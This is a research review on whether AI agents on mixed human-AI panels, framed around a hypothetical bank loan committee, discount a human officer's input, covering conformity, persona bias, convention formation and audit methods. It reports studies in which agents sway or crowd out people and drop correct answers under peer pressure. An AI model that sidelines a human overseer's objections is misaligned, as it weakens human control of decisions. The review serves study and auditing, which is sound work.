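A bank could accidentally create a similar situation if it printed "safety-audited agent" beside each AI's note and only "human" beside the officer's. The agents might then treat the officer as the one member without a credential. No one has tested this, and a model may not think of a person as an "unaudited agent". But the credentials in the experiment were, like these labels, unverified statements in a prompt.

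### Choosing the similar peer over the correct one

In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), Lei, Wang and colleagues gave each agent only two peers, who disagreed with each other, so neither peer's answer had a majority. They assigned every agent a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values logic. One peer had a similar persona, which might be a data scientist, and the other had a different one, which might be an artist. The table shows the agents' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when the two peers' personas differed most.

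| | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from the similar peer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 34 points, but one from the dissimilar peer raised it by only 5. DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from the dissimilar peer. When the two personas were almost equally similar to the agent's own, GPT-4o did about equally well whichever peer was right. Hiding the personas nearly eliminated the favoritism, so it came from the persona descriptions rather than the answers.

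In other tests, GPT-4o favored similar peers even when they were outnumbered three to one, especially on subjects that were difficult for it. Telling it to judge answers only on their correctness reduced the bias more than two longer procedures that had it argue both sides or imagine neutral advisers.

These effects are much larger than the gap between AI and human majorities, but the two studies measure different things. Lei and colleagues' agents were playing human characters, like the agents in the trust games, and may have sided with similar peers to stay in character. Some personas suggest expertise, so preferring the data scientist on a technical question could be reasonable. None of the peers were labeled human or AI, so the study is only indirectly relevant to the loan panel. If the bank describes its agents as quantitative credit analysts and the officer as someone who knows the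 local shopkeepers, those descriptions could matter more than the word "human".

### Do current models still follow majorities?

Soffer and colleagues tested models that are older and smaller than those a bank would probably use today. The other participants were scripted, as in the experiments on advice, so the human could not explain the answer or object again.

The best current models still follow majorities, though not toward every answer. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in each sentence 100 times; one sentence, for example, described a plain-looking soup as "surprisingly" something. The model then chose from two suitable words and two fillers, before and after seeing that other participants all preferred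 the suitable word it had chosen less often.

With ten participants, the share of choices for the group's word rose by an average of 49 points if the model had sometimes written that word itself, and by 30 points if the model had never written it but it was close in meaning to the model's favorite. There was no increase if the word changed the meaning of the sentence. Most of the effect was already present with five participants. For words the model had sometimes written, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted least, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted most, by 73.

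Since more than one word could fit, following the group wasn't necessarily a mistake. Many loan applications also have reasonable arguments for both approval and rejection. Four agents that agree could easily sway a fifth on such a loan, even if they couldn't persuade it to make an obviously bad decision. The experiment didn't label participants as AI or human, so it doesn't show whether the best current models would follow four humans as readily.

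## What happens when people and agents talk in the same group?

In the experiments with scripted majorities, the human who disagreed with the AIs appeared only as a letter beside a label. A real loan officer can explain an objection, drop it or raise it again the next week. Over many loans, a panel also develops habits without voting on them, such as which risks its members mention and what they call them. Agents could set most of these habits even if they aren't biased against the officer.

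In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched such habits form in live groups with different numbers of agents.

### Forty rounds with the same shape

Each group had 24 players and one tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the players at random, and every player described the figure in one English sentence. Partners then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores, and the researchers instructed the agents to collect as many points as they could. The researchers supplied no vocabulary, so players could agree only by adopting one another's descriptions.

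The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can interpret images. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not which partners were AIs or how many AIs there were. The agents' prompt called the partner "Player 2" and did not mention people.

The table shows how similar the players' descriptions were in the final round, with identical sentences scoring 1. The last column shows which side had moved further toward the other's opening descriptions.

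| Share of agents | People and agents | Similarity in the final round | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.751 | Agents, but possibly by chance |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.534 | People |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.594 | People |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.725 | People |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. With three agents, agreement was 8% higher than in the all-human group, because the agents adapted to the people. Agreement was 23% below the all-human level with eight agents and 15% below it with twelve, as neither side fully adopted the other's way of describing the figure. With eighteen agents, agreement recovered, but this time the people had adapted to the agents.

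Members of the group with three agents therefore agreed with each other about as well as members of the group with eighteen, but the two groups settled on very different descriptions. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with eighteen. A language model rated each final description from 0 to 1 on how much it compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 for the group with three agents and 0.05 for the group with eighteen.

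The study's main weakness is that each row of the table comes from a single group. A description that catches on early can spread through a whole group, so another 24 players in the same proportions might have produced a different result. The statistical tests compare players within these groups, so they can't rule that out. It is somewhat reassuring that agreement was also poor in two further groups with eight agents, which the researchers ran with altered instructions.

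### Whose words and whose ideas?

Chen and colleagues also traced where the lasting descriptions came from. They took the words that appeared in all of the last five rounds and counted who used each word in the three rounds after it first appeared. They did the same for concepts, which they identified by grouping descriptions with similar content.

In the group with eight agents, the agents scored 60.7% on what the paper calls their contribution to the final words. The score adjusts for the size of each side, so 50% would mean that an average agent and an average person contributed equally. At 60.7%, an average agent used the lasting words about one and a half times as often as an average person did while the words were new. Since agents made up a third of the group, they accounted for roughly 44% of these early uses.

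People still contributed more than their share of the ideas in that group. The paper's ratio of the agents' concept score to their word score implies a concept score of only about 36%. With eighteen agents, the concept score reached 100%. No person used any lasting concept in the first three rounds after it appeared. The score adjusts for the agents holding three-quarters of the seats, so that share doesn't explain the result, but the result comes from six people and one picture.

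### How similar agents become the center of a group

Before anyone had seen a partner's sentence, two agents' descriptions were far more alike than two people's. One person might see a rabbit and another a dancer, while the agents all listed much the same triangles and squares. The agents' similarity isn't surprising, since they all ran on the same model.

The agents also changed less. In the first 20 rounds, people moved toward their partners' wording more than agents did. In the last 20, both people and agents copied less and repeated themselves more, but this shift was more than twice as large in people. People explored at first and then settled, while the agents stayed close to where they started.

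Because pairing is random, these two differences affect how much agents influence people. In a group with three agents, a person meets an agent in about 5 of the 40 rounds and otherwise reads other people's varied descriptions. With eighteen agents, the person meets one in about 31 rounds and reads nearly the same description each time. Copying that description is the easiest way to earn a high score, and each person who copies it makes it more common, giving others more reason to do the same. With eight or twelve agents, people keep meeting both kinds of partner, and neither kind of description is common enough to dominate.

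No individual agent had to be especially persuasive. The researchers estimated how strongly each player pulled partners toward the player's own wording, and the scores of agents and people did not differ significantly in any group. The two groups with the most agents had a few agents with unusually high scores, but the researchers can't tell whether this was due to chance.

People lost influence because they were more varied and flexible than the agents. This explanation doesn't require the agents to distrust people. The agents weren't told that any partner was human, so they couldn't have been reacting to a source label or to out-group membership. They could have recognized human sentences by their style and copied them less, but Chen and colleagues report how much the agents copied overall, not whether they copied people less than other agents.

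Something similar could happen on the loan panel. Four agents built on one model might write "customer concentration" whenever a business depends on one buyer. The officer, who would have written that the buyer's new manager is shopping around, might adopt that phrase because the agents respond to it more readily. The panel would then lose the most useful part of the warning. The tangram game doesn't show how likely this is, because its players earned money only by agreeing and no description was right or wrong, so they didn't have the officer's reason to keep their own wording.

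### Accommodating, persistent and weaker agents

To test this explanation, the researchers kept eight agents and sixteen people in each group but changed how the agents behaved. In one group, they told the agents to reuse their partners' phrasing. The final descriptions were about as similar as before, but the ratio of the agents' concept score to their word score fell from 0.60 to 0.34. The agents still influenced the wording, but their influence on the ideas fell relative to their influence on the wording.

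In another group, the researchers told the agents to keep their own wording. Agreement fell by a further 10%, and the ratio of concept score to word score rose to 1.30. These agents made it harder for the group to agree, but the ideas that lasted were more often theirs, at least relative to the words. The ratio can rise because the concept score goes up or the word score goes down, so it is a better guide to the kind of influence the agents had than to the amount.

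In a third group, the agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model from the same family. Agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725, slightly above the all-human level, and the ratio fell to 0.46. Chen and colleagues explain that the smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people had no steady description to move toward and settled on one among themselves.

If they are right, more capable agents could displace people more than weaker ones do, even if they are no less willing to listen. But confirming this would take more than one group per model, and the evidence covers only two models from one family. A still more capable model might be better at noticing what people mean and adapting to it.

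### People's resistance to AI partners

The only distrust the researchers measured was people's distrust of AI. After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether the partner in each had been a human or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Ratings were about 0.46 points lower when people thought the partner was an AI, even after the researchers controlled for how similar the description was to the person's own and to the group's average. People were more willing to adopt descriptions close to that average.

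Chen and colleagues treat the lower ratings as resistance to AI. But people could also have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description. They also rated the descriptions in hindsight, and may have copied some of them during the game.

In the group with eighteen agents, the preference reversed, and people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt a description when they attributed it to an AI. Yet they agreed less with their group's final description than people did in the group with three agents. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the six people conformed to the group's norm without being convinced by it. Six people are too few to establish that, but if the officer conformed in the same way, a bank that saw the officer using the agents' language and voting with them might mistake this for real agreement.

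### When agents adapt to people

Other experiments give a more mixed picture of who adapts to whom. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people developed shared ways of describing things, as did pairs of language models, but mixed pairs did worse, sharing fewer words and making more mistakes than pairs of people. When the researchers prompted the models to write more like people, the descriptions became about as short as people's, but mixed pairs still shared fewer words and made more mistakes. People in that version couldn't reliably tell when they were talking to an AI, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the worse results. The mixed pairs' results fit the poor agreement in Chen and colleagues' groups with eight and twelve agents.

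In a creative search task, however, being in a mixed group mainly affected the agents. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compares mixed groups with all-human and all-agent groups. Agents did clearly better and used a more varied vocabulary when people were in the group, while people did about equally well with or without agents. The researchers conclude that human contributions guided the agents toward more productive ideas.

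In the tangram game, a person with an unusual description lost points until they gave it up, whereas in a creative search an unusual idea can help the group. People's variety may therefore have reduced their influence in the tangram experiment and increased it in the creative one. A loan discussion has elements of both tasks, since the panel needs new information early on and a decision at the end.

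Agents were also easy to sway in *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), in which players tried to convert each other to their own opinions in short conversations. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, took part anonymously and discussed topics such as climate-conscious diets, according to *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a survey of research with groups of language models. The reported odds imply that agents changed their opinion about 22% of the time and people about 4% of the time. The odds that a person changed their mind were 6.25 times as high with a human partner as with an agent.

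These agents yielded more than people did, the opposite of what we would expect if they dismissed human opinions. But the 22% is an average over human and AI partners, so it doesn't show which kind of partner influenced them more. The models are also several generations old. And a tendency to give in to everyone would not help the officer much when four agents are also talking to one another.

### One person and two models

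In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied groups closer in size to the loan panel. They tested debate, a proposed method for supervising advanced AI in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In one debate, the judge had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported research into them and then lost interest.

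In one version, 105 people each judged a debate and then discussed it with two other judges, both language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4). Nobody told the people who the others were. The researchers gave one model a true belief about the general topic and the other a false one, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They told each model to respond from its belief, which it could revise if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

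The table shows how many judges had the right answer at each stage, and how many changed their answer during the discussion.

| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after the discussion | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Models with the true belief | 83.7% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 1.2% | 11.6% |
| Models with the false belief | 22.1% | 32.6% | 24.4% | 12.8% | 20.9% |

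The people improved slightly at each stage, though chance could account for the gains. The models improved during the debate, then lost most of that improvement in the discussion. Models with the false belief switched answers most often. About a third of them did so during the discussion, compared with about a seventh of the people. The models' stated confidence stayed between 84 and 89 out of 100 at every stage, whether they were nearly always right or usually wrong.

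The study doesn't report whether the models moved toward the person's answer, but how often the two models agreed with each other is indirect evidence. They agreed in 33.7% of rooms both after the debate and after the discussion. There were only two possible answers, so whenever the models disagreed, the person sided with one and left the other outnumbered. If the outnumbered model had usually given way, the models would have agreed much more often after the discussion.

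This shows that the models did not simply follow the person, but it does not show that they discounted the person. The researchers had instructed the models to hold opposing beliefs, so a model that did not change its position may have been following instructions. The models had also written their opening arguments before the person joined the chat, which left less room for a real exchange. To tell whether they discounted the person, we would also need to know how often an outnumbered model changed its position when a third model, rather than a person, broke the tie.

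The researchers ran panels of three language models, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but there are no matching figures from the mixed rooms. In these panels, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time and a judge in the majority 8%. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a right answer almost twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). When the seven judges ran on different models and had different personas, they gave up right answers less often than wrong ones (11.1% against 27.8%). Someone who is right but outnumbered might therefore be less likely to give up their answer in a more varied panel. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas, and none of these judges was human.

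### Few live studies record whom the agents believe

Live experiments with mixed groups are no longer rare, but very few record how agents respond to the same kind of message from a person and from another AI. Most measure what happens to the people or to the group as a whole.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes one of the larger experiments, with 240 people and 240 agents in 24 rooms of 20. Eight rooms had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15, so the results depend much less on how one group happened to behave than those of the tangram game. But the players chose between roads instead of discussing anything, and the agents didn't know that people were taking part.

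*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) uses a closer setup, in which one person leads three language models that each hold different information. But it scores the person's leadership rather than the agents' trust in the leader.

*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found that students contributed about as much when some of their teammates were secretly AIs. They sent a median of 10 messages without AI teammates, 12 with supportive ones and 11 with contrarian ones, and these differences could be due to chance. They also shared the talking about equally in all three conditions. So agents don't necessarily crowd people out of a conversation. But the loan officer could post as many notes as ever and still have no effect on the vote.

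People may also focus on the agents rather than on one another. In the group ethics discussions in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants often addressed their questions and criticisms to the language models, so they talked less with each other. They said they could be more direct with the models because they didn't worry about hurting them. If a bank put two officers on the panel to support each other, they might spend their time arguing with the agents instead.

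*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 games of Werewolf, each with one person and seven language models. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others try to vote them out. The researchers recorded who won and how long players survived, but not whose messages the models believed. Even if a model did distrust the human, it could have been playing well, since the game requires players to suspect each other.

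### Agents that help people to be heard

An agent can also increase people's influence on a decision. Two large experiments used a language model as a facilitator that guided the discussion but had no vote. In both, groups did a hidden-profile task, in which each member knows some facts that the others don't and the group can identify the best option only by combining these facts. Groups of people are often bad at this because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

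In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged it would help. It could summarize the discussion, argue against an early consensus or encourage a quiet member to speak. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't steer anyone toward the right answer.

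All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of the groups with one. The success rate was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or sent each member private messages. When it wrote to the whole group, the members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, instead of 1.7.

This measure of success counts only unanimous groups, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading the last member to agree, rather than from better judgment. Every group had a reason to settle its differences, because participants knew they would earn a bonus only if all three chose the right candidate.

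Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found a similar effect on participation but no effect on decisions. They asked 281 groups of five people to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each group had either no help, a short reminder to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of groups without help and 47% of groups with a human facilitator. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

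Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. But 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human facilitators made no significant difference either.

The groups often had enough information to do better. If they had added up the pros and cons that their members mentioned, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of those without help would have chosen the best city. But their decisions depended more on what they heard about the city that had looked best to each member at the start. People shared the facts but didn't give them enough weight, and the agents could make the same mistake with what the loan officer tells them.

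The different results could have several causes. Córdova and colleagues told their participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so a group that had collected the facts only had to count them. Alsobay and colleagues' groups had to decide for themselves how much humidity matters compared with friendly residents. The facilitators also differed. Córdova and colleagues' used a newer model and argued against early agreement, while Alsobay and colleagues' mainly asked people to contribute and kept track of pros and cons.

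Only humans made decisions in these two experiments, so neither shows how agents with votes would treat what a person says. They do show that an agent can join a group without reducing people's influence, and that its role in the group matters. On the loan panel, one agent's job could be to ask the officer for details and check that the others had answered the objection.

That agent probably shouldn't make the objection on the officer's behalf. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system that let a person in the minority send a message to a language model, which put the point to the group without naming the sender. People in the minority took part more, but they felt less safe speaking up, found the task more demanding and were less satisfied with how the group decided. They were more satisfied when the model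 only raised counterarguments of its own. The researchers suggest that people who speak through an AI may lose their sense of owning the argument and some of their long-term influence.

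## How could discounting of humans be measured?

Few of the live experiments recorded whom the agents believed, and many of the scripted ones changed other details along with the word "human". The bank could do better by repeatedly rerunning its agents on an old loan application, changing one detail each time.

### The same note under two labels

The simplest test uses one note, such as a warning that a loan applicant's largest customer is about to leave. The note is headed "Reviewer 5 (human)" in half of the runs and "Reviewer 5 (AI)" in the other half. Every run starts in a fresh conversation, and nothing else changes. If the agents reject the loan more often under the AI label, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the label caused it.

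The two labels should suggest the same expertise, unlike the "experts" and plain "LLMs" that Bajaj and Tiganj compared. If one heading is "senior loan officer, 20 years in commercial lending", the other might be "credit-analysis AI, tested on 20 years of commercial loans". No two such descriptions are exactly equal, so the bank should try several pairs. Haverals and Martin worried that their first labels, which named a famous French writer and GPT-4, gave the human more prestige. They repeated the test with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". The models preferred the human label by about as much each time.

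The labels should also give the same track record. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) showed three open models an argument from another agent that disagreed with them. The agent was described as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of the other agent's answer, relative to the model's own, by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Changing the ordinary person to a professor multiplied them by 1.01 to 2.2. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than an agent with no description.

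Without a record, a gap between the labels may only reflect each model's estimate of reliability. The bank should still run both versions, because its real panel may well not include a record.

A third version of the note, with no label, shows whether the agents are giving the AI extra weight or penalizing the human. Chae and colleagues included such a baseline in their test of self-labels and other-labels. Six of their ten models raised their scores for a selection labeled as their own and lowered them for one labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the self-label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the other-label. Without the baseline, all nine would have shown the same pattern, a higher score under the self-label than under the other-label. An unlabeled note is not fully neutral, however, because a model may treat it as written by a person.

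### Separating the label from the style

To measure how much the officer loses by writing like a person, the bank needs two versions of the note, one in the officer's words and one in an AI's, and has to show the agents each version under each label. Swapping the label on one note doesn't measure this. The table gives invented results for how often the agents reject the loan after reading the note.

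| | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's wording | 20% | 30% |
| AI's wording | 35% | 45% |

In everyday work, the bank would see only the 20% and the 45%, a gap of 25 points. The other two cells show that the label accounts for 10 of those points and the wording for 15. The two effects may not always add up this way. If the 45% were 60% instead, the AI label would add 10 points for a note in the officer's words but 25 points for a polished one, and the bank would have to report both figures.

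The AI's version must make the same claims as the officer's, with the same confidence. Otherwise the agents may be responding to extra information, as they could have been in the first résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues. Someone at the bank should compare the two versions before the test.

In Haverals and Martin's study, models chose the AI's passage 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. These results average 47%, close to an even split, so the texts made little difference. Half of the gap between them is 17 points, which is how far the labels moved the choice in either direction. The 556 people in the study chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped ones, so labels moved them by only about 7 points. A human comparison like this shows whether a model's reaction to a label is unusually strong, though it can't show what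 the right answer is.

### Weight of advice

Counting rejected loans reveals only the notes that changed a decision. When the decision is a number, researchers can measure smaller effects with the weight of advice, which is how far a decision-maker moves from a first estimate toward an adviser's, as a share of the whole distance:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an agent first estimates that the bank can safely lend $100,000, and a reviewer recommends $140,000. If the agent settles on $120,000 when the reviewer is labeled as an AI, the weight is 20/40, or 0.50. If it settles on $110,000 when the same reviewer is labeled as human, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25.

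The formula doesn't work when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. This happened in 2.3% of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of people with schizophrenia, and the researchers left those answers out. The weight can also rise above 1 if the final estimate overshoots the advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports a frequency of about 6% for this in earlier research and follows the common practice of counting such weights as 1. Weights below zero need more care in a test for discounting. If an agent lowers its estimate because a human told it to go higher, it is reacting against the human, and deleting that case as an error would hide the strongest evidence of discounting.

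People usually move less than halfway toward advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering about 17,000 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

*Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) used a related measure on GPT-4. The agent saw two predictions and then made its own, without giving a first estimate. The closer its prediction was to a source's, the more weight that source received. If a human predicted 60, an algorithm predicted 80 and the agent answered 75, the human's weight would be 0.25. The sources were labelled "human", "machine learning" or neither, and the researchers swapped their order and adjusted for each one's error in the previous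 round.

When both sources had large errors, the human label lowered a source's weight by 1.5 points out of 100 compared with no label, while the machine-learning label had no clear effect. With smaller errors, the human label lowered the weight by 1.2 points. Both differences are tiny, and the first is only about twice its standard error. The paper also concludes that the agent penalized human errors more severely than algorithmic ones, but in its large-error test the extra penalty per unit of error was almost the same for both, and slightly larger for the algorithm. The study is more useful as an example of how to measure weights than as evidence that GPT-4 discounted humans.

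### How much weight does the human deserve?

Weights of 0.50 for the AI and 0.25 for the human may look unfair, but whether they are depends on how accurate the two are. Suppose the agent's and the adviser's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Their accuracy then comes down to error variance, which is the average of their squared errors. Call the agent's own variance *A* and the adviser's *H*. If the agent gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of its final estimate is (1 − *w*)²*A* + *w*²*H*, which is smallest when

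*w* = *A* / (*A* + *H*)

If the human's variance is three times the agent's, the best weight is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, so the agent in the example weights the human correctly. If the two variances are equal, the best weight is 0.50, and the agent gives the human half the weight that their accuracy justifies. The best weight would then cut the agent's error variance by 50%, while a weight of 0.25 cuts it by 37.5%. The human's input can therefore improve the decision even when the agent discounts it badly, which could make the bias hard to notice from the results alone.

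The formula also shows why equally accurate estimates don't always deserve equal weight. Suppose an agent combines its own estimate with two equally accurate ones, one from another copy of the same model and one from the officer. The two copies tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, while the officer's errors are independent of theirs. The best weights are then about 47% for the officer and 26% for each copy. An agent that gave each estimate a third of the weight would give the officer too little, even though the split would seem fair.

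Agents that have already talked to each other may be even less independent. In an experiment by Batra and colleagues, three copies of a model debated questions they had initially disagreed on. After twelve rounds, the three were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each copy reconsidered alone. An agent that counts three such peers as three separate opinions will underrate a single person who disagrees.

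Few decision-makers give advice the ideal weight, whoever the adviser is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people gave advice less influence than it deserved, and less than half the influence even when the adviser was more accurate than they were. Language models can instead give advice too much weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), advice that contradicted a model's answer changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had about the right effect.

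The bank should therefore compare each weight with its own benchmark, then compare the two differences. An agent that gives the AI a weight of 0.9 and the human 0.6, when both deserve 0.5, trusts both too much but still favors the AI.

### Yes-or-no decisions

When the panel only approves or rejects a loan, the bank can measure changes in an agent's confidence. The best scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the loan is sound divided by the chance that it isn't. On this scale, a given piece of evidence moves the agent's confidence by the same amount, whatever the agent believed before. If a reviewer is right with probability *q* on good and bad loans alike, their opinion should move the log-odds by log(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

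In the earlier example, the approval of an AI that is right 90% of the time is worth +2.20, and the objection of an officer who is right 60% of the time is worth −0.41. The total is 1.79, or 86% confidence. If the agent ends up at 88% instead, the objection moved it by only 0.20, about half as much as it should have. Dividing the actual movement by the ideal movement gives a score, where 1 means the agent gave the objection the correct weight and 0 means it ignored the officer.

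Researchers can calculate the log-odds from the probabilities an open model assigns to "yes" and "no". With closed models, they can often only run the same case many times and count the answers.

### Ignoring a report or trusting it less

An agent that gives the officer an average weight of 0.25 might give 0.25 every time, or it might give 0.50 half the time and ignore the officer otherwise. An experiment from October 2026 shows how to distinguish these two cases.

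Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, gave language models a puzzle with two urns. One contains mostly red chips, and the other contains mostly blue chips in the same proportion. The model sees one chip and must judge which urn it came from. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its color. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate the participant's reliability before using the report.

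The value of a report has an exact formula. If *p* is the share of the majority color in each urn and *q* is the participant's reliability, a report of "red" should raise the log-odds of the red urn by

log[((1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)) / (*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1))]

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the model starts out considering both urns equally likely. A red chip it sees itself makes the red urn 70% likely, while a report of a red chip from someone who is right 80% of the time makes it 62% likely. If the model assumes the person is right only 50% of the time, the report changes nothing. However different the urns are, the report can never add more than log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) to the log odds, which is the value of the officer's opinion in the formula above.

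Arnold and colleagues treat an answer of exactly 0.5 as a refusal to assess the participant. They have good evidence that this is a separate decision from trusting someone a little less, because models often answered 0.5, but at most 1.4% of answers in any setup fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

The researchers changed only the description of the participant. GPT-5.6 Luna, when set to reason at length, declined to assess 46% of the participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. It rated the Black participants it did assess slightly higher, at 0.85 against 0.81. For male professors, these two effects canceled out. The model declined to assess 27% of the Black professors and 10% of the white ones, yet the average reliability was 0.77 for both. An audit that compared only the averages would have found no difference. GPT-5.6 Terra declined to assess white participants more often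 than Black ones, and Claude Opus 5 always gave an assessment.

The participant was never described as an AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether models discount humans. The bank could use the same method by reporting how often each label leads to a weight of zero and, separately, the average weight in the remaining cases.

The study also shows that a test's wording can easily affect its result. In one setup, adding a warning that reports "are not always accurate" raised the share of Black participants the model declined to assess from 34% to 72%. Models also declined more often when a participant was described with an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed, than when there was no description. A test that adds "human" to a note should therefore also include a version with an irrelevant label, such as "Reviewer 5 (third floor)".

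A single-round test may also overstate the bias in a long-running panel. When the researchers scored the models' estimates over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true, the gap in trust between Black and white participants fell below 0.02 in four of five models.

### Replaying a real discussion

The bank can measure discounting by saving the discussion just before an agent votes and rerunning that vote many times, with the officer's note under its original label in some runs and labeled "AI" in others. Comparing the votes shows whether the note would have had more influence coming from an AI. A live discussion doesn't allow this comparison, because each message affects the ones after it, so the officer and an agent can't make the same point under the same conditions. Rerunning the vote without the note shows whether the note had any influence, but this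 doesn't measure discounting, because a weak argument has little influence whoever makes it.

The bank must also rerun the vote with nothing changed, since models don't always give the same answer twice. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes this method for thirty games in which language models had to work out who was on which side. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day and replayed the day with one player's messages reworded. They also ran two unchanged replays for each player and day to see how much the results varied without any rewording.

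Editing a discussion can have side effects too. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers removed the messages that seemed to have led an agent to make a certain point. The agent made the point in 95.8% of unchanged replays and 2.1% of replays without those messages. It still made the point in 96.0% of replays when the researchers reworded the context but kept its content, so the drop came from removing the content rather than from editing in itself.

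Repetition can hide a person's influence. Suppose the officer warns about the customer and an agent then repeats the warning. Removing only the officer's note may not change the vote, even though the officer raised the problem first. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) addresses this by removing messages one at a time and in groups, and by removing random messages for comparison. If removing a whole group changes the outcome but removing any single message in it does not, the messages were redundant.

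Batra and colleagues measured the effect of attribution alone by swapping the labels on an agent's own previous answer and another agent's answer, leaving the text of both unchanged. Labeling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent chose the answer in it by between 2.1 and 3.7, while moving the text within the prompt had almost no effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar swap, and also a meaningless message in the usual format to test whether receiving any message matters. Neither study labels a message as human, but the bank could add that label in the same way.

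If a relabeled note leads an agent to ask the officer a question, the replay can't include the answer, because nobody knows what the officer would have said. The method therefore works best for a single vote or reply and becomes less reliable the further the replay runs past the change.

### Replies, adoption and the final text

The bank can also count how often people get a reply, without rerunning anything. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) measured this in online discussions among 221 students. The share of students who received no reply was 63% in discussions without AI, 27% in those with ordinary AI agents and 21% in those with agents that had human-like personas. On the loan panel, the useful comparison is between how often the agents reply to the officer and how often they reply to an agent that posts at the same stage.

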